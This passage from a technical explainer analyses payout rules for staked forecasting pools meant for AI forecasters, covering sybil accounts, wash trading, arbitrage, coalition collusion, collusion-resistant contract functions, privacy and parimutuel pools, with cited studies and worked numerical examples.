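The organiser can instead remove the cap and pay strictly in proportion to stake, but this lets one wealthy operator hold much of the pool. Or it can verify who owns each account and apply the cap to each owner. Verification takes staff time and turns away operators who want to stay anonymous, and a company could still enter through affiliates that look independent.

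### Rewards for taking part

An organiser that wants to attract forecasters may add money to the pool. If it shares 100 dollars equally among 20 accounts, each receives 5 dollars. An operator that has one of those accounts and opens 20 more then holds 21 of the 40 and collects 52.50 dollars, even if its reports are worthless. Schemes in which nobody can lose have the same fault. Lambert and colleagues warn that they reward uninformed forecasters, encourage sybils (extra accounts run by the same operator) and are impractical for large groups that anyone can join.

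The best recent evidence from a forecasting platform is *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which looked for accounts on the prediction market Polymarket that trade among themselves without taking a real position. Its algorithm first scores each account by how regularly it closes its positions, then repeatedly adjusts the score towards those of its trading partners. Accounts score high if they regularly close positions and trade mostly with others that do the same. The algorithm flagged 14% of the 1.26 million accounts that had ever traded, and nearly 25% of all trading volume. The flagged share of weekly volume peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back to about 20% in early October.

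These are estimates, since nobody has a confirmed list of fake trades to check them against. But some patterns are hard to explain innocently. One group of 200 accounts, all with display names beginning "MAY", traded over 116 million contracts almost entirely with each other and lost a combined $57.86.

Such trades earn nothing in the market itself, and Sirolly and colleagues found that clusters of these accounts typically lost money overall. The traders were probably hoping for an airdrop, a handout of new tokens to past users in proportion to their activity. Sirolly told Fortune (2025) that peaks in wash trading were more likely to be linked to rumours of a token than to news about the events. Polymarket charged no trading fees and did not check identities, so extra accounts were easy to run. A sybilproof payout rule would not have helped, because the airdrop would have been separate from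 the market's payouts.

An organiser can remove the gain from splitting by sharing its subsidy in proportion to stakes. Forecasters with more capital can then collect more of the subsidy, even if they know nothing. Charging an entry fee as large as the reward also removes the gain, but it cancels the reward.

A refundable deposit does little to deter someone from opening extra accounts. At 5% annual interest, tying up 10 dollars for a week costs an operator about a cent, far less than the several dollars they might expect to collect per account. To be a deterrent, the deposit has to be forfeitable if the organiser finds linked accounts, and finding them takes a lot of work. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) describes how reviewers of a Binance airdrop took back rewards from suspected accounts, then examined appeals by hand before confirming any as sybils. The resulting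 dataset has 23,240 confirmed sybils but isn't a representative sample. Multi-account schemes also don't always make a profit. *Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms* (2025) modelled the rewards and costs of reported groups of airdrop hunters and found net losses for some.

Detection based on partial evidence can punish the wrong participants. *ZAPs* (2026), a study of rewards on decentralised finance platforms, found that penalising accounts on such evidence would have confiscated most of the legitimately earned rewards, because the heaviest genuine users behave so regularly that they look automated. In a pool for AI forecasters every participant is automated, so automated-looking behaviour would be even weaker evidence of splitting.

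### Prizes for the highest scores

Paying only the top-ranked forecasters discourages honest reports even when everyone has one account. *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. If entry is free, extra accounts make exaggeration much safer. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, so an operator with 32 accounts can submit every combination as reports of 0 and 1, and one account is certain to get a perfect score. Ten questions would take 1,024 accounts, which software could easily manage.

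Metaculus, a forecasting platform whose competitions are free to enter and pay prizes by rank and performance, relies on identity rules. Its 2025 rules allow one entry per person, void all entries from anyone who submits more, and let it demand proof of identity from winners. For bots, Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, with a prize pool of 58,000 dollars, allowed one prize-eligible bot per user. Checking only the winners keeps costs down, but someone running the 32-account scheme needs to claim a prize with only one account, and the organiser would have to connect that account to the 31 losing ones.

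Numerai, a hedge fund that pays outsiders for stock predictions, had trouble enforcing such a rule, according to one participant in the forum thread *How was the tournament at the beginning of numerai?* The participant, who joined in August 2016, recalled that before the fund could take away stakes, some people uploaded thousands of random predictions. Many broke the one-account rule, and finding and removing connected groups took a lot of time. This is one person's memory, with no figures to confirm it.

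An organiser that wants a single large prize can award it by lottery instead. In the lottery that Chen and colleagues built on weighted scores, an operator's chance of winning depends on its total stake and its scores, so splitting the stake across accounts doesn't change it. However, the best forecaster often loses by chance. Participants must also put up money, which excludes some who would have entered a free contest.

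### Forecasts that count every account equally

Splitting a stake can distort the published forecast even if it earns nothing. Suppose nine forecasters each stake 1 dollar and report 0.3. An operator also believes 0.3 but wants the published average to be high, perhaps because it has a bet elsewhere. If it stakes 1 dollar on a report of 0.9, the average is 0.36 and its expected loss is about 32 cents. If it spreads that dollar over 91 accounts that each report 0.9, the average rises to 0.85, but its expected loss is still about 32 cents because the payout rule is sybilproof.

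Ratings of AI agents show how misleading it can be to give every account equal weight. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined feedback that accounts had left about agents on three blockchains. Almost all of it came with no evidence that the reviewer had used the agent, and the study flagged 40.6% of these records on Ethereum, 92.6% on Base and 96.3% on BSC as sybil feedback. On Base, records that claimed proof of payment had the same 92.6% rate, so asking for evidence did not help when reviewers could simply declare it. An unweighted average of forecasts also counts every account equally, so it has the same weakness.

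Weighting reports by past accuracy does not solve this if new accounts are free. An operator can open many accounts, give them different reports and keep the ones that happen to do well.

Weighting by stake stops the gain from splitting. Numerai scores unstaked predictions for free but gives them no weight in the combined model that its fund trades. But weighting by stake also lets participants buy influence, sometimes cheaply. In the example, the operator would have to stake 91 dollars to push a stake-weighted average to 0.85. Its stake would then be most of the pool, and it would expect to lose only 2.95 dollars.

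## Preventing risk-free profit and collusion

In a weighted-score pool, a forecaster that knows nothing about the question can make a certain profit with a single account if the other participants disagree, by reporting the stake-weighted average of their reports. In the earlier example, A staked 1 dollar on a report of 0.9 and C staked 2 dollars on 0.3, so this average is (0.9 + 2 × 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.5. Suppose B stakes its dollar on 0.5 instead of its honest 0.6. Whether or not the event happens, B scores 0.75, and the stake-weighted average score of A and C is 0.67. B's multiplier is 1 × (1 − 1/4) = 0.75, so its payoff is 0.75 × (0.75 − 0.67), or 6 cents.

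### Where the sure profit comes from

The Brier score squares errors, so reports that are spread out score worse on average than a single report at their centre. The gap equals the stake-weighted variance of the reports, which is 0.08 for A and C. An honest forecaster therefore expects to earn

stake × (1 − stake ÷ total staked) × (variance of the others' reports + squared gap between its belief and their average)

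If B believes the probability is 0.6, reporting it honestly has an expected payoff of 0.75 × (0.08 + 0.01), or 6.75 cents. B could instead make a certain 6 cents by reporting 0.5, without doing any research. The honest report has the higher expected payoff, as incentive compatibility requires, but it loses 2.25 cents if the event doesn't happen, so a cautious B might well prefer the certain 6 cents. If B staked 97 dollars on 0.5 instead of 1 dollar, it would make a certain 23 cents, close to the limit of 24 cents that A's and C's stakes allow.

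B doesn't have to hit 0.5 exactly. Chen and colleagues worked out the full range of reports that cannot lose. B's payoff if the event happens rises with its report, and its payoff if the event doesn't happen falls. The range runs from the report where the first payoff reaches zero to the report where the second does. For the Brier score, with stake-weighted averages taken over the others' reports q, the ends are

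lower end = 1 − √(average of (1 − q)²)

upper end = √(average of q²)

For B this gives 0.426 to 0.574. Its honest report of 0.6 is just outside, which is why honesty carries some risk.

Chen and colleagues note that someone seeking this profit in a sealed pool cannot know the others' average. This gives some protection, but software could estimate the average from similar questions or a public market price, and a late entrant can calculate it if the pool displays reports before it closes. The profit is also small when forecasters broadly agree. If their reports have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around an average of 0.5, the safe range is only 0.4975 to 0.5025, and the profit is at most a quarter of a cent per dollar staked.

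### Why changing the scoring rule doesn't help

The problem affects far more than the Brier score. Chen and colleagues proved that a sure profit exists whenever the others disagree, in any wagering mechanism with three properties:

- Each forecaster's payoff changes continuously with its report.
- Nobody loses money when all the reports are the same.
- Normality, in the version from the 2014 work: if another forecaster switches to reporting B's belief, B's expected payoff falls.

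Suppose everyone reports B's belief, so that B cannot lose. Under normality, moving the others' reports away from that belief, one at a time, raises B's expected payoff with each move, so an honest B expects a strictly positive payoff whatever it believes. In particular, a report of 1 earns money if the event happens, and a report of 0 earns money if it doesn't. As B's report rises gradually from 0 to 1, the payoffs in the two outcomes must be equal at some point in between, unless a report at one end already earns money in both outcomes. An honest forecaster whose belief is at that point expects a positive payoff, and since the two payoffs are equal, both must be positive.

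This proof doesn't use budget balance or even incentive compatibility, so changing the scoring rule or letting the organiser keep a profit isn't enough to avoid its conclusion. The second property is also hard to give up. Any anonymous mechanism that never costs the organiser money and never requires forecasters to accept an expected loss must pay everyone zero when all their reports and stakes are identical. Chen and colleagues therefore gave up normality.

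### The no-arbitrage payout rule

Their rule keeps the multiplier from weighted scoring but changes the standard of comparison:

payoff = stake × (1 − stake ÷ total staked) × (own score − score of a baseline report)

The baseline report depends only on the other participants' reports and stakes. With the Brier score, the simplest choice is the average of their reports, weighted by stake. Weighted scoring compares B's score with the average of A's and C's scores, which is 0.67. The new rule compares it with the score their average report would have earned, which is 0.75. B now gets zero if it reports 0.5, and with any other report it gains in one outcome and loses in the other.

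| | Baseline report | Payoff if yes | Payoff if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reports 0.9) | 0.40 | +0.2625 | −0.4875 |
| B (reports 0.6) | 0.50 | +0.0675 | −0.0825 |
| C (reports 0.3) | 0.75 | −0.4275 | +0.4725 |
| Organiser | | +0.0975 | +0.0975 |

The organiser keeps 9.75 cents, the sum of the sure profits that A, B and C could each have made under weighted scoring (1.5, 6 and 2.25 cents). The rule therefore meets only the weaker standard of budget balance. In general, the organiser cannot lose money if each baseline lies within the range of safe reports. Chen and colleagues describe one baseline under which the organiser makes no profit when every report is on the correct side of one half.

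The organiser shouldn't simply hand its profit back to the same forecasters. The profit grows with the disagreement between reports, so each forecaster would then have a reason to exaggerate. The organiser could spend the money on running costs instead.

Designers have little room to improve on this form. Chen and colleagues proved that if payoffs vary smoothly with reports, any mechanism that is incentive compatible and individually rational, and that gives no single forecaster a sure profit, must compare each forecaster's score with the score of some baseline report. Splitting a stake across accounts doesn't create a sure profit either, at least with the average baseline. An operator whose belief equals the baseline expects zero profit from one honest account, and Chen and colleagues' sybilproofness theorem implies that it can't expect more from several.

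The paper's example of the loss of normality has three forecasters with equal stakes and reports of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The second forecaster's baseline is the average of 0.1 and 0.7, which is 0.4, so its payoff is zero. If the first forecaster switches to 0.4, the baseline rises to 0.55. With one-dollar stakes, the second forecaster now expects to make 1.5 cents, even though it believes the first forecaster's report has improved.

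This can leave an informed forecaster unpaid. In the same example, suppose the true probability is 0.4. The second forecaster then has the best report in the pool but earns nothing, while the other two lose an average of 4.5 cents each to the organiser. Weighted scoring would have paid the second forecaster 6 cents. Paying nothing is defensible, because the organiser could have calculated 0.4 from the other two reports. But it gives operators no reason to pay for research that may only confirm the consensus.

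### What a coalition can gain

Groups whose members disagree can also profit by colluding, even without knowing what anyone outside the group has reported. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2011) proves that in a weighted-score pool, any such group can increase its total payoff in every outcome, unless it includes all the participants.

Suppose A and B tell each other their beliefs and both report the average, 0.75. Their combined payoff if the event happens rises from 40.5 to 42.75 cents. If it doesn't happen, their combined loss falls from 49.5 to 47.25 cents. They are 2.25 cents better off either way, and C is 2.25 cents worse off.

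To share this gain, B can pay A 7.5 cents if the event happens, and A can pay B 22.5 cents if it doesn't. Each then earns 1.125 cents more than it would have by reporting honestly, whether or not the event happens. These payments amount to a private bet at a probability of 0.75, with A backing yes. A and B have settled their disagreement privately instead of in the pool, where it was costing them money.

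For the Brier score, a coalition that reports its stake-weighted average belief gains

(1 − coalition's share of all stakes) × (sum over members of stake × squared gap between belief and common report)

Members who disagree more therefore gain much more. In Chun and Shachter's example, two forecasters with beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 gain nine times as much as two with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6. The gain comes from forecasters outside the coalition, so it also depends on how much they stake. When many forecasters with similarly varied beliefs stake equal amounts, the total gain is largest when the coalition holds half the stakes, although a smaller coalition gains more per member.

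Suppose a coalition holds half of a 1,000-dollar pool. It gains about 63 cents if its members' beliefs have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and 10 dollars if the standard deviation is 20 points. These sums are modest, but the members earn them without risk and could use software to collude this way on thousands of questions.

Other scoring rules need a different common report. With the spherical score, another standard proper rule, members with beliefs of 0.1 and 0.4 always gain by both reporting 0.275, but not always by both reporting their average, 0.25. For any proper scoring rule on a yes-or-no question, some common report guarantees the members a gain.

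Forecasters may join a coalition without knowing it. Chun and Shachter describe a web portal that accepts forecasts on behalf of a pool and pays each customer what the pool would have paid. If the portal secretly submits the customers' average instead of their individual reports, it makes a guaranteed profit whenever the customers disagree, even if it knows nothing about the question. A company that entered forecasts on behalf of several AI operators could do the same.

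Members of an open coalition might lie to each other. Chun and Shachter found that honesty inside the coalition is an equilibrium under the quadratic (Brier) score if the coalition submits its members' weighted average, the members share the gain in proportion to their weights, and each member expects the others' average belief to match its own. The last condition is demanding because a forecaster that thinks it knows better than its partners doesn't meet it.

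Looking for identical reports won't catch a coalition whose members report slightly different probabilities. If A reports 0.76 and B reports 0.74, they still gain 2.24 cents whichever outcome occurs, compared with 2.25 cents if their reports were identical.

The no-arbitrage rule doesn't stop coalitions either. With the average baseline, A and B together gain 3 cents whatever the outcome if they both report 0.75. A's baseline rises from 0.40 to 0.45 and B's falls from 0.50 to 0.45, while C's stays at 0.75, so C's payoff doesn't change. The organiser pays the 3 cents, and its profit falls from 9.75 to 6.75 cents. This is still better than weighted scoring, because honest outsiders no longer pay for the collusion and so have less reason to leave.

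### What collusion does to the forecast

A coalition can take money from other participants without changing the forecast that the organiser publishes. The stake-weighted average of the reports is 0.525 when A, B and C are honest, and it is still 0.525 when A and B both report 0.75. The scoring rule here is quadratic and the organiser uses only the weighted average, which Chun and Shachter identify as the one significant case in which collusion does not damage the information.

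Collusion makes the reports less useful for most other purposes. In the example, it raises the unweighted median from 0.6 to 0.75. It can also change the unweighted average if the colluding forecasters have different stakes. If A and C collude and both report their stake-weighted average of 0.5, the unweighted average of the three reports falls from 0.6 to 0.533.

Collusion also hides disagreement from the organiser. Two independent forecasters who both say 0.75 are more reassuring than one who says 0.9 and one who says 0.6. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) warn in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* that the organiser may therefore put too much confidence in the combined forecast. The organiser also can't use track records to tell which colluder is better, because A and B now have the same score on every question. An organiser that weights forecasters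 by past accuracy would then weight A and B equally in later forecasts, even if one is better.

A coalition that wants more than a sure profit may also change the average forecast. Chun and Shachter point out that an intermediary seeking the highest expected payoff should submit its own forecast for every customer. If it handled the stakes of A and B and believed the probability was 0.6, the stake-weighted average would fall from 0.525 to 0.45, and the organiser would think it had three forecasters' opinions when it had only two.

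A lone forecaster who collects the sure profit does less harm. If B reports the average of the others' reports, the average doesn't change, but the forecast leaves out whatever B knew and the organiser counts one opinion too many.

### Attempts at a collusion-proof rule

The simple bet described at the start works when there are only two forecasters. The one with the lower score pays the other the difference between their scores. This bet is budget balanced and truthful, and the pair can't gain by colluding because their payoffs always sum to zero. Collusion becomes a problem when there is a third forecaster, who can lose money to the other two.

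Later work found strictly truthful rules that stop coalitions from making a sure gain, which Chun and Shachter had thought unlikely. It did so mostly by dropping the stakes and having the organiser pay. These designs, called *contract functions*, are formulas that turn everyone's reports and the outcome into payments.

**Restricting the reports.** Freeman and colleagues found a rule that works if nobody can report a probability too close to 0 or 1. Let n be the number of forecasters, let D be the sum of their reports minus n/2, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each forecaster receives

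Dᵏ + k × (x − own report) × Dᵏ⁻¹

where k is an even number that the organiser chooses. The rule is strictly truthful because Dᵏ is a convex function of each forecaster's report, and the payment follows the standard recipe for turning such a function into a proper scoring rule. A coalition's total payment depends only on the sum of its members' reports, so moving closer together without changing the sum gains nothing. If k is large enough, raising the sum increases the total when the event happens and reduces it when it doesn't. No change can then help in both outcomes.

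If there are n forecasters and reports must lie between ε and 1 − ε, k must exceed (n + 2)/(2ε). With five forecasters and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, k must be above 35, and Freeman and colleagues estimate that payments could reach about 10¹³ dollars. If reports could range from 0.01 to 0.99, the limits on the prediction market PredictIt, k would have to be above 350.

The organiser can scale the payments down, but the incentives then disappear for most questions. In the example with five forecasters and k = 36, the organiser could set the scale so that nobody can gain or lose more than a million dollars when all the reports are close to 0.9. Each forecaster would then have less than a trillionth of a cent at stake when all five report 0.6.

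The formula is also poorly suited to rewarding skill. The difference between two forecasters' payments depends on their reports but not on the outcome, so the better forecaster can easily receive less.

Freeman and colleagues also looked for rules that accept any report but make honesty only weakly optimal, so a forecaster can't expect to gain by lying but may do just as well as by being honest. If the organiser applies the same proper scoring rule to each forecaster separately, it can prevent a coalition from making a sure gain only by offering at most two pairs of payments, where a pair is the payment if the event happens and the payment if it doesn't. For example, the organiser could pay a dollar for each report on the correct side of one half. This rewards being right but, like an ordinary bet, pays the same for a report of 0.6 as for one of 0.9.

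Another option is to pay everyone the score of the median report. A group that moves the median lowers its own payment in one of the outcomes, and a forecaster whose report might be the median does best by reporting honestly. But everyone gets the same amount, whether their own report was good or bad.

Freeman and colleagues therefore add a small fraction of the median's score to the right-side-of-one-half payment. The fraction has to be small because forecasters could otherwise collude. If both parts had full weight, three forecasters that believe 1, 1 and 0 could all report 0.5 and raise their total from $1 to $2.25 if the event doesn't happen, and from $5 to $5.25 if it does. With nine forecasters, one tenth is a safe fraction. A forecaster that believes 0.7 and reports 0.8 then loses a tenth of a cent on average if its report sets the median, and nothing if it doesn't. Freeman and colleagues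 call such rules compelling practical options, but an incentive that small will not pay for much research.

**Raising the penalty.** Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, found the first strictly truthful rule that prevents sure coalition gains without restricting reports. With m forecasters, each receives

own score − (m − 1)² × score of the others' average report + a small adjustment

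With equal stakes, Chen and colleagues' no-arbitrage rule makes the same comparison, up to scale, but gives the others' average a weight of 1. When coalition members move their reports closer together, their own scores improve, but each also improves the average that counts against its partners. The second effect is too small to cancel the first at a weight of 1, but cancels it exactly at a weight of (m − 1)². The coalition's total then depends only on the sum of its reports, and changing that sum raises the total in one outcome and lowers it in the other. The small adjustment handles borderline cases where the total would otherwise stay the same in one outcome.

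Without that adjustment, the rule gives a weight of 81 for ten forecasters and the Brier score. If all ten are certain and right, each must pay the organiser 80 dollars. The organiser can add a fixed 80 dollars to every payment without affecting incentives, but it then owes them 800 dollars in total if all ten are certain and wrong. The rule pays the group most when its forecasts are most wrong, because each member profits from the others' errors.

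This lets a coalition profit in expectation if its members are willing to take risks. Neyman and Roughgarden describe a case in which everyone believes the probability is one half but reports certainty. In the ten-person pool with the added 80 dollars, each forecaster would get 20 dollars by reporting 0.5. If all ten report 1, each gets nothing if the event happens and 80 dollars if it doesn't, so each expects 40 dollars. This doubles their expected payment and leaves the organiser with no honest forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden call this *expected arbitrage*, meaning that the coalition's expected payment rises according to its members' beliefs, though its payment need not rise in every outcome. The rules from Freeman and colleagues don't prevent it either. Under the restricted-report rule with k = 36, five forecasters who all believe 0.7 can nearly quadruple their expected payment by all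 reporting 0.71. Under the rule that adds a fraction of the median's score, three forecasters with beliefs of 0.6, 0.6 and 1 can raise their total expected payment by all reporting 0.7.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) proposes preventing expected arbitrage by grouping forecasters at random after they have all reported. In one version, the organiser puts forecasters into random pairs and pays each its own score minus its partner's. In the other, the organiser arranges them in a random ring and pays each its own score minus that of the forecaster behind it. Payments in a ring always sum to zero, and payments in pairs do so when the number of forecasters is even.

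The argument has a gap, however, because the proof for pairs considers only two colluders who draw each other, and the proof for rings assumes that colluders sit next to each other. Suppose A and B, with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.6, enter a four-person pool that uses random pairs, and both report 0.75. One time in three they draw each other, and their total is zero whether or not they collude. Otherwise, they make 4.5 cents more between them than if they had reported honestly, whatever the outcome. Colluding therefore never leaves them worse off, and it gains them 3 cents on average. Averaged over the draw, both versions pay the same as Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, which Chun and Shachter had already shown to be open to collusion.

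| Design | Prevents coalition gains? | Budget balanced? | Accepts stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted scores | No | Yes | Yes |
| No-arbitrage rule with average baseline | No | Organiser keeps a profit | Yes |
| Restricted reports | Sure gains only | No | No |
| Right side of one half, plus median | Sure gains only, and honesty is only weakly optimal | No | No |
| Penalty of (m − 1)² | Sure gains only | No | No |
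| Random pairs or rings | No | Yes, with an even number for pairs | No |

With three or more forecasters, none of these designs is budget balanced, strictly truthful and safe from coalitions all at once. Freeman and colleagues suggest that adding budget balance to the requirements might be a way to prove that no such rule exists. Until someone settles the question, the organiser of a staked pool has to limit collusion by other means, such as sealing reports and checking who controls each account. How much effort this deserves depends on whether AI forecasters actually coordinate.

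### What the others can learn from their payoffs

Budget balance also limits how well a pool can keep reports secret. Because the payoffs sum to zero, all the participants but one can add up their payoffs and work out exactly what the last one won or lost. Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016) point out in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* that this makes strong privacy impossible in a useful budget-balanced pool.

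In the example, if the event happens, A and B together win 40.5 cents, so C must have lost 40.5 cents. If stakes are public, A and B can also work out C's report once the organiser pays out, even though the bids were sealed. A's score was 0.99 and its payoff per dollar was 0.2775, so the pool's average score was 0.7125. Subtracting the contributions of A and B from that average leaves a score of 0.51 for C, which means that C reported 0.3.

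Cummings and colleagues were thinking of employees who might hesitate to bet against their own company's project. An AI operator worries instead that rivals who recover its reports on many questions could learn to imitate its model. They could also predict its next report, which would help them find the range of reports that earns a sure profit.

The formal version of the result uses *differential privacy*, which requires that changing one participant's report alter the probability of anything the others observe by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. In a budget-balanced pool, the others' payoffs reveal the remaining participant's payoff. If the others may learn very little about that participant's report, its payoff must depend very little on the report. The payoffs would then be almost entirely noise and give participants hardly any incentive to forecast well.

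Cummings and colleagues avoid this by balancing the budget only on average. Their mechanism replaces each score in the pool's average with a random number that has the right expected value, and it multiplies expected payoffs by 1 − e^(−ε) so that nobody can lose more than their stake. When ε is 1, changing one participant's report can change the probability of another's payoff by a factor of at most about 2.7, and expected payoffs are about 63% of those under weighted scoring. Honest reporting remains optimal, but coalitions still gain on average because expected payoffs remain proportional to weighted scoring's.

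The noise is tolerable in a large pool. With 100 forecasters staking a dollar each and ε = 1, the standard deviation of the organiser's profit or loss is at most about 7 dollars. In the pool of A, B and C, each payoff could have a standard deviation as high as 42 cents per dollar staked, which would hide most differences in skill.

The mechanism hides reports but not stakes. Cummings and colleagues considered extending it to hide both, but this would reduce expected payoffs much further. With ten forecasters, stakes between 1 and 10 dollars and ε = 1, the most direct extension would reduce expected payoffs to less than 1% of those under weighted scoring. They believe some reduction of this kind is unavoidable, though they did not prove it. If an operator's stakes reveal how confident its model is, the operator would have to hide that information another way, such as by staking the same amount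 on every question.

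## Using a pari-mutuel pool that accepts probabilities

Weighted scoring and the no-arbitrage rule both return most of every stake. *Eliciting and Aggregating Information for Better Decision Making* (Freeman, 2018) gives an example in which four forecasters stake a dollar each and report 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With weighted Brier scores, none of them can lose more than about 36 cents, and their individual maximum losses add up to 90 cents of the 4 dollars staked.

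The forecasters at 0.1 and 0.7 could do better by betting directly against each other. Suppose the one at 0.7 puts up 40 cents on yes, the one at 0.1 puts up 60 cents on no, and the winner takes the dollar. Each expects to gain 30 cents, whereas they expect only 16 and 13 cents from the pool. Both can cover the side bet with money they could not have lost in the pool.

Freeman argues that bettors go where they can win large amounts, and points out that racetracks, bookmakers and betting exchanges leave bettors no such side bets to make.

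### Why an honest pool leaves some bets unmade

A pool is *Pareto optimal* if it leaves no side bet that would benefit at least one forecaster and that no participant would refuse. This definition assumes that forecasters believe their reports, and it considers only side bets that don't make any forecaster risk more than its stake. Freeman shows that a pool is Pareto optimal exactly when there is a dividing probability such that every forecaster who reports a higher probability risks its whole stake on yes, and every forecaster who reports a lower one risks its whole stake on no.

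The impossibility result mentioned earlier comes from the 2017 work of Freeman and colleagues on the double clinching auction. No pool without randomness can be Pareto optimal, individually rational, weakly incentive compatible and weakly budget balanced at the same time. This holds for any number of forecasters, even if they all stake the same amount.

Two forecasters who disagree must bet at some price between their beliefs, and at least one of them can get a better price by pretending to disagree less. To illustrate the proof, suppose forecasters D and E stake a dollar each. D believes the probability is 1/3, and E believes it is 0.1.

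1. The pool cannot make D risk its whole dollar on yes. D would need 3 dollars back to break even, and the pool holds only 2. The dividing probability must therefore be D's own report, which means that E risks its whole dollar on no.
2. E would be in the same position with any other report below 1/3. All those reports must earn the same return, or E would sometimes lie to get the best one. The return must also satisfy a forecaster whose belief is only just below 1/3, and that forecaster needs 1.50 dollars back if the event doesn't happen.
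3. E's gain of 50 cents has to come from D, because the organiser never pays. So D loses at least 50 cents if the event doesn't happen and gains at most a dollar if it does. With a belief of 1/3, D's expected profit is zero at best.
4. If D reports 1/4 instead, the same reasoning gives E only 1.33 dollars back. D then loses 33 cents or gains a dollar, since any worse terms would give an expected loss to a forecaster that really believed 1/4. D now expects to make 11 cents, so it lies.

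In the general proof, N forecasters stake a dollar each and the liar gains (N − 1)/(N + 1)² dollars, which is about 11 cents with two forecasters and 1 cent with a hundred.

An organiser can have any three of Pareto optimality, budget balance, individual rationality and incentive compatibility, but not all four. Weighted scoring is not Pareto optimal. Selling unlimited bets at a fixed price is not budget balanced, because the organiser may lose money. Confiscating every stake satisfies everything except individual rationality, so nobody would enter. A pari-mutuel pool has the other three properties but is not fully incentive compatible.

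### How the pool sets its price

Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale analysed the *parimutuel consensus mechanism* in 1959. It keeps the racetrack's payout rule and gives each bettor an automatic proxy:

1. Each forecaster gives its proxy a report and a stake.
2. The proxy bets on whichever side has the higher expected return at the current odds, judged by that report.
3. The bets change the odds, so some proxies switch sides. This continues until none of them wants to switch.
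4. The organiser pays out at the final odds.

The proxies do the last-minute switching that racetrack bettors would otherwise do themselves. Once the proxies stop switching, the share of the money on yes is the *price* of a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens. Everyone who reported a probability above the price has bet on yes, and everyone below it has bet on no. Eisenberg and Gale proved that exactly one such price exists.

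Freeman and Pennock give an example with four forecasters in which the price is 0.6.

| Report | Stake | Amount bet | Payoff if yes | Payoff if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 on no | −1.00 | +1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 on no | −1.00 | +1.50 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 on no | −2.00 | +3.00 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 6 on yes | +4.00 | −6.00 |

The organiser can find this price without running any proxies. At any trial price below 0.6, forecasters with reports above the price hold at least 9 of the 11 dollars (82%), so their bets would push the price up. At any trial price above 0.6, those with reports above the price hold at most 6 dollars (55%), so the price would fall. At 0.6, the forecaster who reported exactly that probability is indifferent between the two sides, so the pool uses just enough of that forecaster's stake to balance the odds and returns the remaining dollar.

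For the same reports and stakes, far more money changes hands than under weighted scoring. The amount is 4 dollars instead of 56 cents if the event happens, and 6 dollars instead of 97 cents if it doesn't.

Freeman and Pennock also showed that this is essentially the only rule that is Pareto optimal, individually rational, budget balanced, anonymous, sybilproof (for accounts with the same report) and *envy-free*. Envy-free means that no forecaster would prefer another's bet that its own stake could cover. The proof assumes that forecasters with the most extreme reports don't stake too much of the money, a condition that held in more than 99.97% of their simulated pools.

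### What the reports and the price are worth

This pool collects probabilities but pays each forecaster only according to which side of the price its report is on. In the example, the forecaster at 0.8 would have received the same payoff for any report above 0.6. A forecaster that doesn't know where the price will settle still has a reason to be honest, because a false report puts it on the wrong side whenever the price falls between its report and its belief. But a forecaster that expects a price near 0.6 loses nothing by reporting 0.99 when it believes 0.7. AI forecasters can often guess the price from a public market on the same question, so their reports may be a poor guide to how confident they are. Under weighted scoring, by contrast, any exaggeration lowers the forecaster's expected payoff at least a little.

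The price is also a poor substitute for the reports. Suppose ten forecasters stake equal amounts and report 0.80, 0.82 and so on up to 0.98. Their average is 0.89, but the price is 0.82. A price of 0.82 requires 82% of the money to be on yes, which can happen only if most reports are above 0.82. Freeman and Pennock note that Eisenberg and Gale already knew that the odds can ignore some bettors' opinions. An organiser using this pool would do better to publish an average of the reports than the price.

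### When a false report pays

In Freeman and Pennock's example of a profitable lie, three forecasters stake a dollar each and believe the probability of yes is 0.4, 2/3 and 0.8, respectively. If all three are honest, two of the three dollars are on yes and the price is 2/3. That price matches the middle forecaster's belief, so the forecaster expects to break even.

If it reports 0.6 instead, the price falls to 0.6. Its proxy now bets only 50 cents on yes, which buys 5/6 of a contract. The forecaster values that at 5/6 × 2/3, or about 55.6 cents, so it expects a profit of about 5.6 cents. The false report also helps the forecaster at 0.8, which can buy yes contracts at a lower price. Both gains come at the expense of the forecaster at 0.4, whose expected profit falls from 80 to 50 cents.

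To profit from lying in this pool, a forecaster must make a false report that exactly equals the new price. If its belief differs from the honest price, the report must be on the opposite side of the honest price from that belief. If its belief equals the honest price, the report moves away from it. A forecaster that goes too far bets on the side it thinks is overpriced. In this example, a report of 0.45 would put some of the middle forecaster's money on no, at an expected loss of about 9 cents.

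The same forecaster could make the same profit honestly by staking 50 cents instead of a dollar. If it reported 2/3, 1.50 of the 2.50 dollars would be on yes and the price would again be 0.6. In general, a forecaster that knows what the others will do can replace a profitable lie with an honest report and a smaller stake, because the lie's only effect is to hold back part of its money. In weighted scoring, by contrast, freedom to choose the stake can be a reason to lie. A forecaster that doesn't know what the others will do may still prefer the lie, because lying commits the held-back money only if the price reaches the false report.

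### How often lying would have paid

Freeman and Pennock tested the pool with forecasts from ProbabilitySports, an online contest in which people gave probabilities for American football games. The data covered 1,643 games from 2000 to 2004, each with 64 to 1,574 forecasters. The contest scored forecasts with the Brier rule but took no stakes, so Freeman and Pennock generated random stakes, scaled to average 1.

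For each game, they picked 50 forecasters, treated each forecaster's real forecast as that person's belief, and tried every report from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They assumed each forecaster knew everyone else's report and stake.

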